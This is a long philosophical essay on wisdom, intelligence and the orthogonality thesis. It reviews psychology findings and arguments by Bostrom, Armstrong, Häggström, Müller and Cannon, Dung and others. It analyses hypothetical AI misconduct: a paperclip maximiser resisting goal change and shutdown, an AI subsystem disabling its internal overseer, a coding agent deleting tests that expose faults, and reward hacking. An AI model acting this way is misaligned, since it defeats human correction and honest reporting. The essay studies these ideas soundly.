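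Self-reports are a flawed way to measure wisdom because wise people know their limitations and may rate themselves modestly, while foolish people may rate themselves highly for lack of insight. Test designers try to correct for this by including statements that an unwise person would happily accept, such as the claim that ignorance is bliss. This has only partly worked, as scores on the widely used Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale still have a correlation of 0.27 with the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale does better, with a correlation close to zero. It asks participants to recall a real conflict with a close friend, including when it happened and what they felt, and then answer 21 questions about how they handled it.

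Performance measures of wisdom have problems too. Their link with intelligence was much stronger for tests of vocabulary and knowledge (0.21) than for tests of abstract reasoning and mental speed (0.07), possibly because articulate people give richer answers in an interview. Interviews also measure how wise people can be when asked to try, and they may be much less wise in everyday life.

Different measures of wisdom also correlate only weakly with one another, usually between 0.2 and 0.4, which is low for tests meant to measure the same thing. Imprecise measures tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is, so wisdom and intelligence may be more closely related than the correlation of 0.115 suggests. But the tests may also be measuring different qualities.

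The table shows how four of the measures relate to intelligence and to agreeableness. Dong and colleagues suggest that agreeableness, a personality trait, may partly capture wise people's concern for others. In Grossmann's task, participants read about a conflict and predict how it will unfold, and coders look for qualities such as perspective-taking and openness to compromise in their responses. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

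| Measure | Who judges | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Coders | 0.22* | 0.04 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning task | Coders | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | The participant | 0.08 | 0.31* |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | The participant | −0.10 | 0.13* |

People whose answers coders rated as wise were no more agreeable than anyone else. Similarly, *How to measure wisdom* found almost no correlation between empathy and Berlin scores (−0.01), though empathy's correlations with three self-report wisdom scales ranged from 0.26 to 0.39. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with a survey of personal values, and only two of the six correlated positively with benevolence.

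One explanation, from Glück and Weststrate (2022) in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, is that measures focused on the cognitive side of wisdom correlate with intelligence, while those focused on the non-cognitive side correlate with values and well-being. The connection between self-reported wisdom and kindness is partly built in, since compassion is one of the three dimensions of the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. It may also be partly because people describe themselves generously on both questionnaires, although Dong and colleagues looked for such a bias and did not find that it explained the result.

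These findings suggest that in humans, the ability to reason wisely about a dilemma and the wish for people to do well are separate enough that a person can have either one without much of the other. They do not suggest that intelligent people are less wise or less kind than others. All of the participants were human, and most came from rich Western countries, so the figures are at best a rough guide to other kinds of minds.

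### The proposal to build wise machines

Grossmann also co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper by psychologists and computer scientists which argues that AI has become smart faster than it has become wise. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its purpose, which is to deal with problems that analysis can't solve. In some of these problems, the values at stake have no common scale, as when someone has to choose between a career and living near an ageing parent. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities, or the rules change while people are still learning them.

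People handle such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself. They include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and stories about what might cause what. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones, by finding the information that a rule or story needs, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking that the result isn't absurd.

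Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust the people who know" are both sensible rules, but here they conflict. Knowing more cardiology would not have helped Daphne choose between them. She had to notice what she didn't know, work out who did, consider whether his knowledge applied to this patient, and then defer to him.

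Johnson and colleagues say that AI systems are weak at this second level. In the 2024 studies they cite, language models often invented an answer rather than admit ignorance, and they misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Those models are now several generations old. Machine wisdom might look different from ours. Humans rely on rules of thumb partly to save effort, and a machine with plenty of computing power could deliberate for longer. But rules of thumb also help when information is missing, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve.

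For safety, they suggest giving machines the right strategies rather than the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's may turn out to be mistaken. For example, a machine could decline any action that risks harm according to at least one of several conflicting norms. It would need metacognition to learn the norms and to avoid overconfidence about them. This approach avoids having to pick a single moral theory, but it still depends on values, because somebody has to decide which norms to include, and a bias towards inaction favours people who are content with how things are.

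Johnson and colleagues also ask whether building wiser machines could backfire, as building smarter ones could. "Perhaps not", they answer, because people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and wise AI might be too. They are right to hedge this claim. People score higher on some tests of wise reasoning if they seek compromise, so a link between high scores and cooperation may partly reflect how the tests are scored. People also cooperate because of guilt, shame and the need to live with their neighbours, and Johnson and colleagues note that AI may not share our emotions. If these are what connect wise thinking with decent behaviour in humans, a machine could think wisely and still not behave decently.

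In another of their examples, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused it. This is good metacognition, and it works just as well if the candidate is corrupt. A swindler will also be more effective if he knows the limits of his knowledge, sees things from his victims' point of view and plans for several outcomes. This kind of wisdom may therefore be compatible with almost any final goal, as intelligence is according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Johnson and colleagues list the misuse of wise AI as an open question.

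A weaker version of their claim survives this objection. Humility, patience and concern for others may appear together in human writing, so in systems that learn from it, training that strengthens one could strengthen the rest. This link would come from the training data, so it might not hold for systems that learned in some other way.

Johnson and colleagues would test whether a machine is wise by starting from the tasks that psychologists use on people. They would write new, detailed dilemmas, including some that an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out a debatably ethical request. Human raters, or other models if their scores agreed with the humans', would score the reasoning as well as the answer. However, a model might learn to display just enough humility to please the raters. Researchers can also test one component of wisdom at a time. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026),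 for example, evaluates epistemic humility in language-model agents that face conflicting knowledge. A good score would be evidence that an agent handled information carefully, whatever its goals.

### Is wisdom just intelligence with better data?

If a swindler can use metacognition, perhaps it is part of intelligence, and perhaps the rest of wisdom is too. Chang (2026) calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" in *Architectural Wisdom* and tries to refute it. According to the thesis, a truly intelligent agent will plan far ahead, consider the people its actions affect, and avoid irreversible damage, because all of these affect whether it achieves its goal. Wisdom would then be intelligence with more computing power and better data.

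Two of Chang's examples fit the thesis better than they fit his reply. In one, a patient with back pain keeps taking painkillers until the underlying injury can't be repaired. The patient presumably wanted a healthy back, so the painkillers were a poor means to his own end, and a more far-sighted patient would have looked for the cause. In the other, someone tells a coding agent to clean up a project, and it deletes tests that would have revealed faults in the code, which the user didn't want. If the agent's goal was to do what the user wanted, it misunderstood the request, and a more intelligent agent might not have.

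The thesis fails when the final goal is the problem. An intelligent paperclip maximiser would plan centuries ahead, avoid irreversible damage to its factories, and study people closely, since they might help it or switch it off. In that sense the thesis would hold. But the maximiser would consider people only as causes of more or fewer paperclips, and extra intelligence would make it better at this without giving it any reason to value their welfare for its own sake.

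In Chang's definition, wisdom differs from intelligence mainly in whose interests a system counts. He says that a wise system must settle three things before it acts: how far into the future to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses it must treat as irreversible. For most goals, a system that is only clever already has reason to look ahead and keep its options open, but it has no reason to count anyone's interests except as a means to its goal.

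Chang's main argument against the thesis is that intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal, while wisdom includes judging whether anyone should pursue it at all. Cleverness is limited in this way by definition, but general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon use the term, includes reflection on goals, so a generally intelligent system could consider whether making paperclips was worthwhile. It would need a standard to judge by, though. If that standard was another of its goals, it could question that goal too, and eventually it would reach one that it had no further goal to judge by. Aristotle thought that reasoning about what to do had to start from a goal like this, and that good character gives a person the right one.

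His other arguments are weaker. He appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but anyone who believes that enough intelligence produces wisdom will reject that thesis, so it can't settle the matter. He also notes that language models have become far more capable in three years and still flatter their users and make things up. This shows that greater capability hasn't eliminated these faults, but it may have reduced them, and he gives no figures to show whether it has. He concedes that smarter systems do, on average, handle long-term consequences and affected people better.

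In the position paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang concludes that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". He proposes a separate layer that checks a system's objectives before the system acts and refers hard cases to people. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that such a layer would work. The people who built the layer would also have to decide whose interests it should consider.

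### Thinking well and wanting the right things

Much of what psychologists and computer scientists call wisdom is metacognition, and metacognition looks like a capability. A system that can recognize when it may be wrong will do better at nearly any difficult task, from diagnosing heart disease to running a fraud. So developers who train systems to succeed at such tasks have a reason to produce metacognition, even if they never think about wisdom. Good ends bring no such general advantage, because they are useful only to a system whose goal is to help people.

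Some of the qualities on researchers' lists combine the two. Johnson and colleagues include "viewpoint balancing", by which they mean recognising and integrating conflicting interests. A negotiator has to recognise what the other side wants if she is to get the better of them, but she can be superb at this without ever letting their wishes influence what outcome she aims for.

Intellectual humility can apply to beliefs or to goals. A system that doubts its beliefs about the world will check them, which helps it achieve its goals. A system that doubts whether its goal is worth pursuing has a reason to go slowly and listen to objections, which would make a powerful system much safer. But it can have this doubt only if it thinks its final goal could be mistaken. A paperclip maximiser that judges every choice by how many paperclips it produces will never conclude that making paperclips was a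 mistake.

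## Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be paired with "more or less any final goal". He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the axes of a graph on which every point is a possible mind. On this view, a machine like the imaginary paperclip maximiser could outthink the whole of humanity and still want nothing but paperclips. That seems absurd, and many people doubt that anything like it could exist.

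### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with a character the philosopher Derek Parfit invented. The man cares about his future pains as anyone would, except for those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan his life flawlessly, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

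Bostrom suspects that people underestimate how much motives could vary because all the minds they know are so alike. He borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: the covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the insect would find her attractive because the artist did. An alien would at least have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its young. A machine need not care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

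The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is only that such agents are possible, not that people could build them or are likely to. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choice. But he also says that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That claim was more convincing in 2012, when he could picture programmers writing a goal into a machine. Developers now begin by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, and a machine with that one goal may not be the easiest kind to make this way.

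### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

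Armstrong begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, so if it were rewarded for paperclips, it would maximise paperclips. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking a similar super-agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the super-agent's goal as well as possible. If it succeeded, its design would describe a brilliant paperclip maximiser that could exist, even though the designer is imaginary. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even if it spent a million years and vast resources on the project.

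This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. Someone who believes that a broad understanding of the world brings certain values with it will expect the super-agent to fail because the task is impossible, like designing a triangle with four sides. But they still need to explain what would go wrong.

Armstrong points out that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, so if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. He extends the range to goals that people would pursue only as a means to something else. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and he is no less clever for being threatened. An AI could be built with the same arrangement inside it. One part would be highly capable and value its own survival above everything, and a cruder part would count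 paperclips and threaten to erase the capable part if there were too few. The whole system would behave like a clever maker of paperclips, at least until the capable part found a way to disable the other.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman machines, because the process of creating one might steer it towards particular goals. People who reject the thesis often believe in convergence, the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. He argues that convergence is plausible only when worded in certain ways. It sounds reasonable that all rational beings would adopt the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would perform the same task. His own wording is loaded too, since "algorithm" suggests a program that sorts lists, not one that can debate ethics. His better argument is that designers with immoral goals would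 do everything they could to stop their machine from developing a conscience. If convergence is true, they must fail every time, even if they know about convergence in advance.

His most persuasive argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects an Oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its actions, so anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why only agents with certain goals could use this ability.

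It is hard to see what the explanation would be, because the same predictions can serve opposite goals. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of whether AI threatens human survival, gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Chess and suicide chess have almost the same rules, but in suicide chess the aim is to lose. Someone who can see where each move leads can use that skill to play either game.

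Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. He says its main use for designers is to warn them that high intelligence won't supply good goals by itself.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that a paperclip maximiser would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. This resistance follows from ordinary planning, as Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

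Suppose the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Its goal while it decides is still to maximise paperclips, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to. It might expect to make a trillion if it keeps its goal, but only a few thousand if it becomes a conservationist and closes its factories, so it keeps its goal. A more intelligent machine would forecast these numbers more accurately, but it would still choose the goal that led to more paperclips.

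The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to maximise them. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

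The same reasoning applies to good goals. Bostrom observes that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. A true friend cares what happens to you, so he wants to go on caring. For the same reason, a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly, though it might stop because of an accident or a fault in its programming.

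There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use such cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version says that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. It is false, because in some environments a clever agent would abandon its goal. The cases don't refute the weak version, which says that for nearly every such pairing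 there is some environment where it can exist.

Bostrom lists other reasons why an agent might change its final goal. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might drop part of a goal if that part took up a lot of memory and rarely affected its decisions. Or it might already have a goal about its own goals, such as to become more compassionate. In each case, the agent judges the change by the goals it has at the time.

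The argument also assumes that the agent has a definite top goal. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have one, so the argument need not apply to them. People do change what they value. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have a child, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might be different, and he recommended building it with an explicit top goal so that its friendliness would last. The companies that make today's language models instead shape a model's behaviour through training, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains its top goal. If such a model has several loosely connected aims, as people do, it may be easier to improve or corrupt than a paperclip maximiser.

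### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to its use in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that people may well build a superintelligent AI and would be unable to control it, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that such an AI could wipe out humanity.

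They think the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence. Each premise may be true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion follows only if both use the word in the same sense.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the second premise becomes doubtful. A person brought up to believe that the purpose of life is to count grains of sand could one day ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. A machine that far surpassed humans in every field should be able to do the same.

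Suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Go programs play better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they only calculate moves on the board. A program would become dangerous only if it worked out that it could win more games by taking over the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason this far beyond the game would not also question whether winning matters.

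They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who decides which battles to fight and may choose to lose one to win the war. But this example helps their case less than they suggest, because a general can give up battles without ever asking whether the war is just. She is revising her instrumental goals, which a paperclip maximiser would also do all the time.

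They also imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They can't find a good reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

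Müller and Cannon consider four replies that a defender of the argument might make:

1. Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
2. They can, but they would not.
3. They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
4. They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones.

They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent being can change its goals for the better, but not that every such being would. The standard argument requires only that some would not.

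### Häggström's answer

Häggström agrees that the first and last replies fail. A superintelligence can do anything a human mind can, so it can reflect on its goals. And a machine's goals are, by definition, what it acts to achieve, so it can't adopt new ones and then ignore them. He thinks how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design. He relies mainly on the third reply, that a superintelligence would rarely revise its final goal because it would judge any revision by the goal it already had.

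If that is right, the standard argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence". The maximiser's thoughts about physics, human psychology and even its own goal all help it make more paperclips. Häggström says he can hardly think of any part of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he would count all intelligence as instrumental.

Häggström answers the question about AlphaGo by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Like us, a superintelligent Go program can consider whether it is better to keep a promise. But greater intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible, because intelligent agents avoid false beliefs. An astronomer, for example, will find it harder than a toddler to believe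 that the moon is made of green cheese. For the Go program, he argues, "better" means "leads to more wins". If keeping a promise would not affect its games, it is not better in that sense, and the program is right to reject the idea.

This puts too much weight on the word "better". A superintelligence would know what people mean by it, and could agree that keeping promises is better in the human sense. Dung's simpler reply, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is that the orthogonality thesis is only about intelligence being independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, and still want only paperclips. It could think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list without being motivated by any of them. Some philosophers deny that anyone could sincerely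 judge an act right and have no motivation to do it, but that is a claim about moral judgement, and the charge of equivocation doesn't depend on it.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion that one of the two authors started to invite criticism of their paper, a commenter describes a situation in which an ordinary, caring person would think just like the Go program. In it, you are inside a simulation full of characters who look human but feel nothing. All the real people, including your children, are in a secret prison. If white wins a certain game of Go, they all go free, and if black wins, they will be tortured forever. You would bribe the characters, seize power over them and get rid of any who might help black. You could reflect on your goals as well as ever, but you would not find any that mattered more than a win for white. The commenter argues that a machine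 could feel this way about Go without any such story.

Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, as an example of a superintelligence whose goal would never change. Someone objected that AIXI cannot reason about goals at all, and the post's author replied that the same point appears in the paper. They are right, and this also limits what we can conclude from Armstrong's idealised agents. AIXI shows that a superb planner can have any goal, but not that the planner would keep its goal if it could question it.

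Häggström's answer defeats the charge of equivocation for any machine with a fixed final goal. Such a machine could have every ability Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence and still be dangerous. But a machine capable enough to escape human control might not have a fixed goal. Häggström also concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist but does not claim to have ruled them out.

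There may also be a middle position, which Häggström credits to Armstrong. A machine's goal might shift as the machine reflects, until it settles on one that no longer changes. Nearly any goal could be the final one if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one could be if all intelligent agents must converge on the true morality. The middle position is that there could be several. A commenter in the forum discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Neither would have to change sides, because their loyalties come from history, not from a mistake in logic. A machine might abandon other goals once it thought about them carefully. Developers would then have fewer final goals to choose from, but they would still have to make sure that the machine settled on a good one.

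Even if reflection would eventually improve a machine's goal, the improvement could come too late. The commenter who described the prison also imagines a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers and proves every possible theorem about Go. Thirty million years later, it stops to reflect and realises that Go doesn't matter.

### Is such a machine likely?

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) thinks that people pay too much attention to what is possible in principle. He notes that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about this because it is so unlikely. He suggests that some combinations of intelligence and goals may also be possible in principle but very unlikely. He also doubts that minds can be ranked by their "level" of intelligence,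 since some kinds of mind may suit some goals better than others.

Goertzel's main point is that people will build and teach the first superintelligence, and its experience of the world will shape it further, so it won't be a random pick from all possible minds. He accepts that a machine indifferent to humans is possible but sees no good reason to call it probable. He complains that Bostrom often hints at a high probability without arguing for one.

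Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis provides no probabilities. That is equally a problem for optimists, since a mind can be far from random and still have bad goals. A company might train a machine to maximise its profits, for example. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says the thesis does not rule out predicting what a particular machine will want. People might predict this from its designers' intentions and competence or, if the machine is a copy of a human brain, from that brain's motives. These predictions depend on how people build the machine, which is what Goertzel wants to discuss.

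Goertzel also doubts that powerful machines would have fixed goals. He argues that if AI systems competed, one that was free to design successors very different from itself might defeat one that always passed on its goal. This weakens the argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. But competition would favour whichever goals helped a system to win, and those might not include concern for people.

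*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect an evolved mind to have some values, but not to expect kind ones, since a fox uses its intelligence to catch hens. It's also unclear how far the argument applies to a machine whose developers decide what it learns from and what they reward.

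Dung finds some support for the thesis in how developers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a specified reward. Developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare, and it will pursue a foolish reward as competently as a sensible one. Video game systems, for example, have moved in circles indefinitely because this earned points, although the designers meant them to play differently. If the reward determines the system's final goal, then goal and skill are independent in these systems.

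Playing a video game requires much less ability than a superintelligence would need. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that they might not be able to, because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Removing one ability would then damage the other. As Dung says, this would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis but would make an immoral superintelligence less likely. That would be true, however, only if systems that recognised what mattered ethically also tended to care about it.

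A modest form of the thesis avoids most of these difficulties. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Goertzel could accept this claim, and it is enough to show that developers need evidence about their machine's goals, however clever it is.

### How much follows from the definition?

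Armstrong admits that some readers may find the thesis that intelligence can go with any goal too obvious to need defending. It is unsurprising if intelligence is defined as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, but a definition can't show that something exists. The definition of a sprinter doesn't mention muscles, yet nobody can sprint without them. Similarly, a machine might be unable to learn to plan well in every field unless it valued something in particular, such as knowledge for its own sake. Dung therefore says that a critic of the thesis should try to show that some abilities require particular final goals. Armstrong's Oracle argument is a reason to doubt that they do, but it concerns a machine that nobody has built.

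The thesis becomes a more substantial claim if intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, because its defenders must then also show that a bad goal could survive reflection. Häggström's argument shows this only for agents with a fixed goal. If intelligence includes good judgement about which goals to pursue, the thesis is false, because an agent with foolish goals would not count as fully intelligent. At most, Chang can conclude from the thesis that skill at planning and prediction does not imply wisdom. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes more than this skill can accept the thesis and still disagree with him.

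Bostrom uses the narrow definition because he wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do, and a system can be extremely powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality. Parfit's man would be a danger to others if he were as indifferent to their pain on future Tuesdays as he is to his own, whether or not anyone called him intelligent.

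## Would knowing what is right make a system do it?

A superintelligence would reason better than people in nearly every field, presumably including ethics. It might find contradictions in moral theories that philosophers have missed for centuries, or better predict whom a new law will hurt. If people behave better when they see clearly what is right, we might expect such a machine to behave very well.

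History seems to offer only limited support. In a short summary of his work, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. Most leading researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population did not. Perhaps the intelligence that made them good at science also helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime drove them from their posts, so they needed no special insight to oppose it. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. A scientist could also see that the regime was evil and do nothing about it.

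### From Socrates to Hume

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly chooses what he knows to be the worse of two options. On this view, a man who drinks too much the night before a journey does so because the pleasure is nearer than the hangover and so looks bigger, and he would drink less if he measured them correctly. Socrates concludes that virtue is a kind of knowledge. A superintelligence would be very good at this kind of measurement, but the drinker is measuring what is good for himself. His knowledge would make him moral as well as prudent only if doing right is always good for the person who does it. Socrates believed that too, but a machine might gain nothing from being good.

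Immanuel Kant held that a rational agent acts only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise fails this test, because if everybody did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the lie would stop working. So for Kant, wrongdoing is a failure of reason. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, notes that if Kant's tradition is right, and intelligence requires coherence, every superintelligence will be ethical. He also cites an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim was to maximise suffering. This Caligula could will that everyone else spread suffering too.

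The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that an agent acts. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argues that every agent regards its purposes as worth pursuing and needs freedom and well-being to pursue any of them, so it must claim a right to both. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Other agents have the same ground, so it contradicts itself if it denies them the same rights. The weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity, but it can guard its power stations without believing that anyone has a duty to leave them alone. If it claims no rights, it can deny ours without contradicting itself.

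David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. He wrote in 1739 that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without changing how it acted, unless it already wanted to do what was right.

Bostrom says Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires.

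### The argument from moral truth

The modern case against Hume's conclusion relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Superintelligence 9*, another guide from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes an objection to the orthogonality thesis based on beliefs that motivate. If intelligent beings acquire more true beliefs, and some of those beliefs bring motives with them, then a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others. The objection is especially powerful if the motivating beliefs include moral truths. Dung, who credits a version of it to Häggström, sets out its premises, and the argument runs like this:

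1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. Intelligent beings can discover these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to do what it ought to do.

The third step is a strong form of moral internalism. Externalists, who reject internalism, think a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motive to do it.

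Many specialists support these premises. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers on 100 questions. Dung gives the figures for metaethicists, who study what morality is and how we could know about it. The percentages include those who only lean towards a view.

| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
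| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

Philosophers as a whole are just as divided over internalism. PhilPapers' survey results page *Moral motivation* (2020) shows that 41.01% of 1,429 respondents favored internalism and 39.33% favored externalism.

But the argument needs both views to be true. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would accept both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung points out, moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists. An externalist can believe there are moral truths, expect a superintelligence to know them all, and still think it might ignore them. Moral realism therefore casts doubt on the orthogonality thesis only when combined with a claim about motives.

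The second step is also less secure than it looks. Realists sometimes argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would know that suffering is bad, just as it would know calculus. But if it made mistakes in calculus, its rockets would miss their targets and it would have to correct them. A paperclip maximiser with false beliefs about suffering could make just as many paperclips. It might discover the moral truth anyway, because it reasons well about everything. It might also settle on a consistent but false moral theory, because reasoning can expose contradictions but several rival theories may contain none.

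### The amoralist

An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but doesn't care about it. For example, a professor of ethics could write excellent papers on honesty, give her friends wise advice, and cheat her tenants without discomfort. Psychopaths may be real examples. The professor appears to judge that cheating is wrong but has no motive to stop, so externalists use people like her as the standard counterexample to internalism.

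Strong internalists reply that she isn't really making a moral judgement. Some say that by "wrong" she means what other people call wrong. Others say that she hasn't fully grasped the concept. But they don't usually deny that she could write the papers and cheat the tenants.

Dung uses this to answer the argument from moral truth. Internalism, he says, is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement and doesn't predict what moral reasoning will cause anyone to do. Suppose a superintelligence declares killing to be wrong, explains why better than any philosopher could, and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists have to conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but they have no reason to think a system couldn't behave this way.

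A critic might answer that this machine lacks some knowledge, and so isn't a superintelligence. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, discusses a view of this kind held by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that people need to be morally responsive to have reliable and accurate moral knowledge. The professor, for example, may fail to notice how frightened one of her tenants is because she has never paid him that sort of attention. Bostrom similarly says that a machine might plan flawlessly but lack a faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts.

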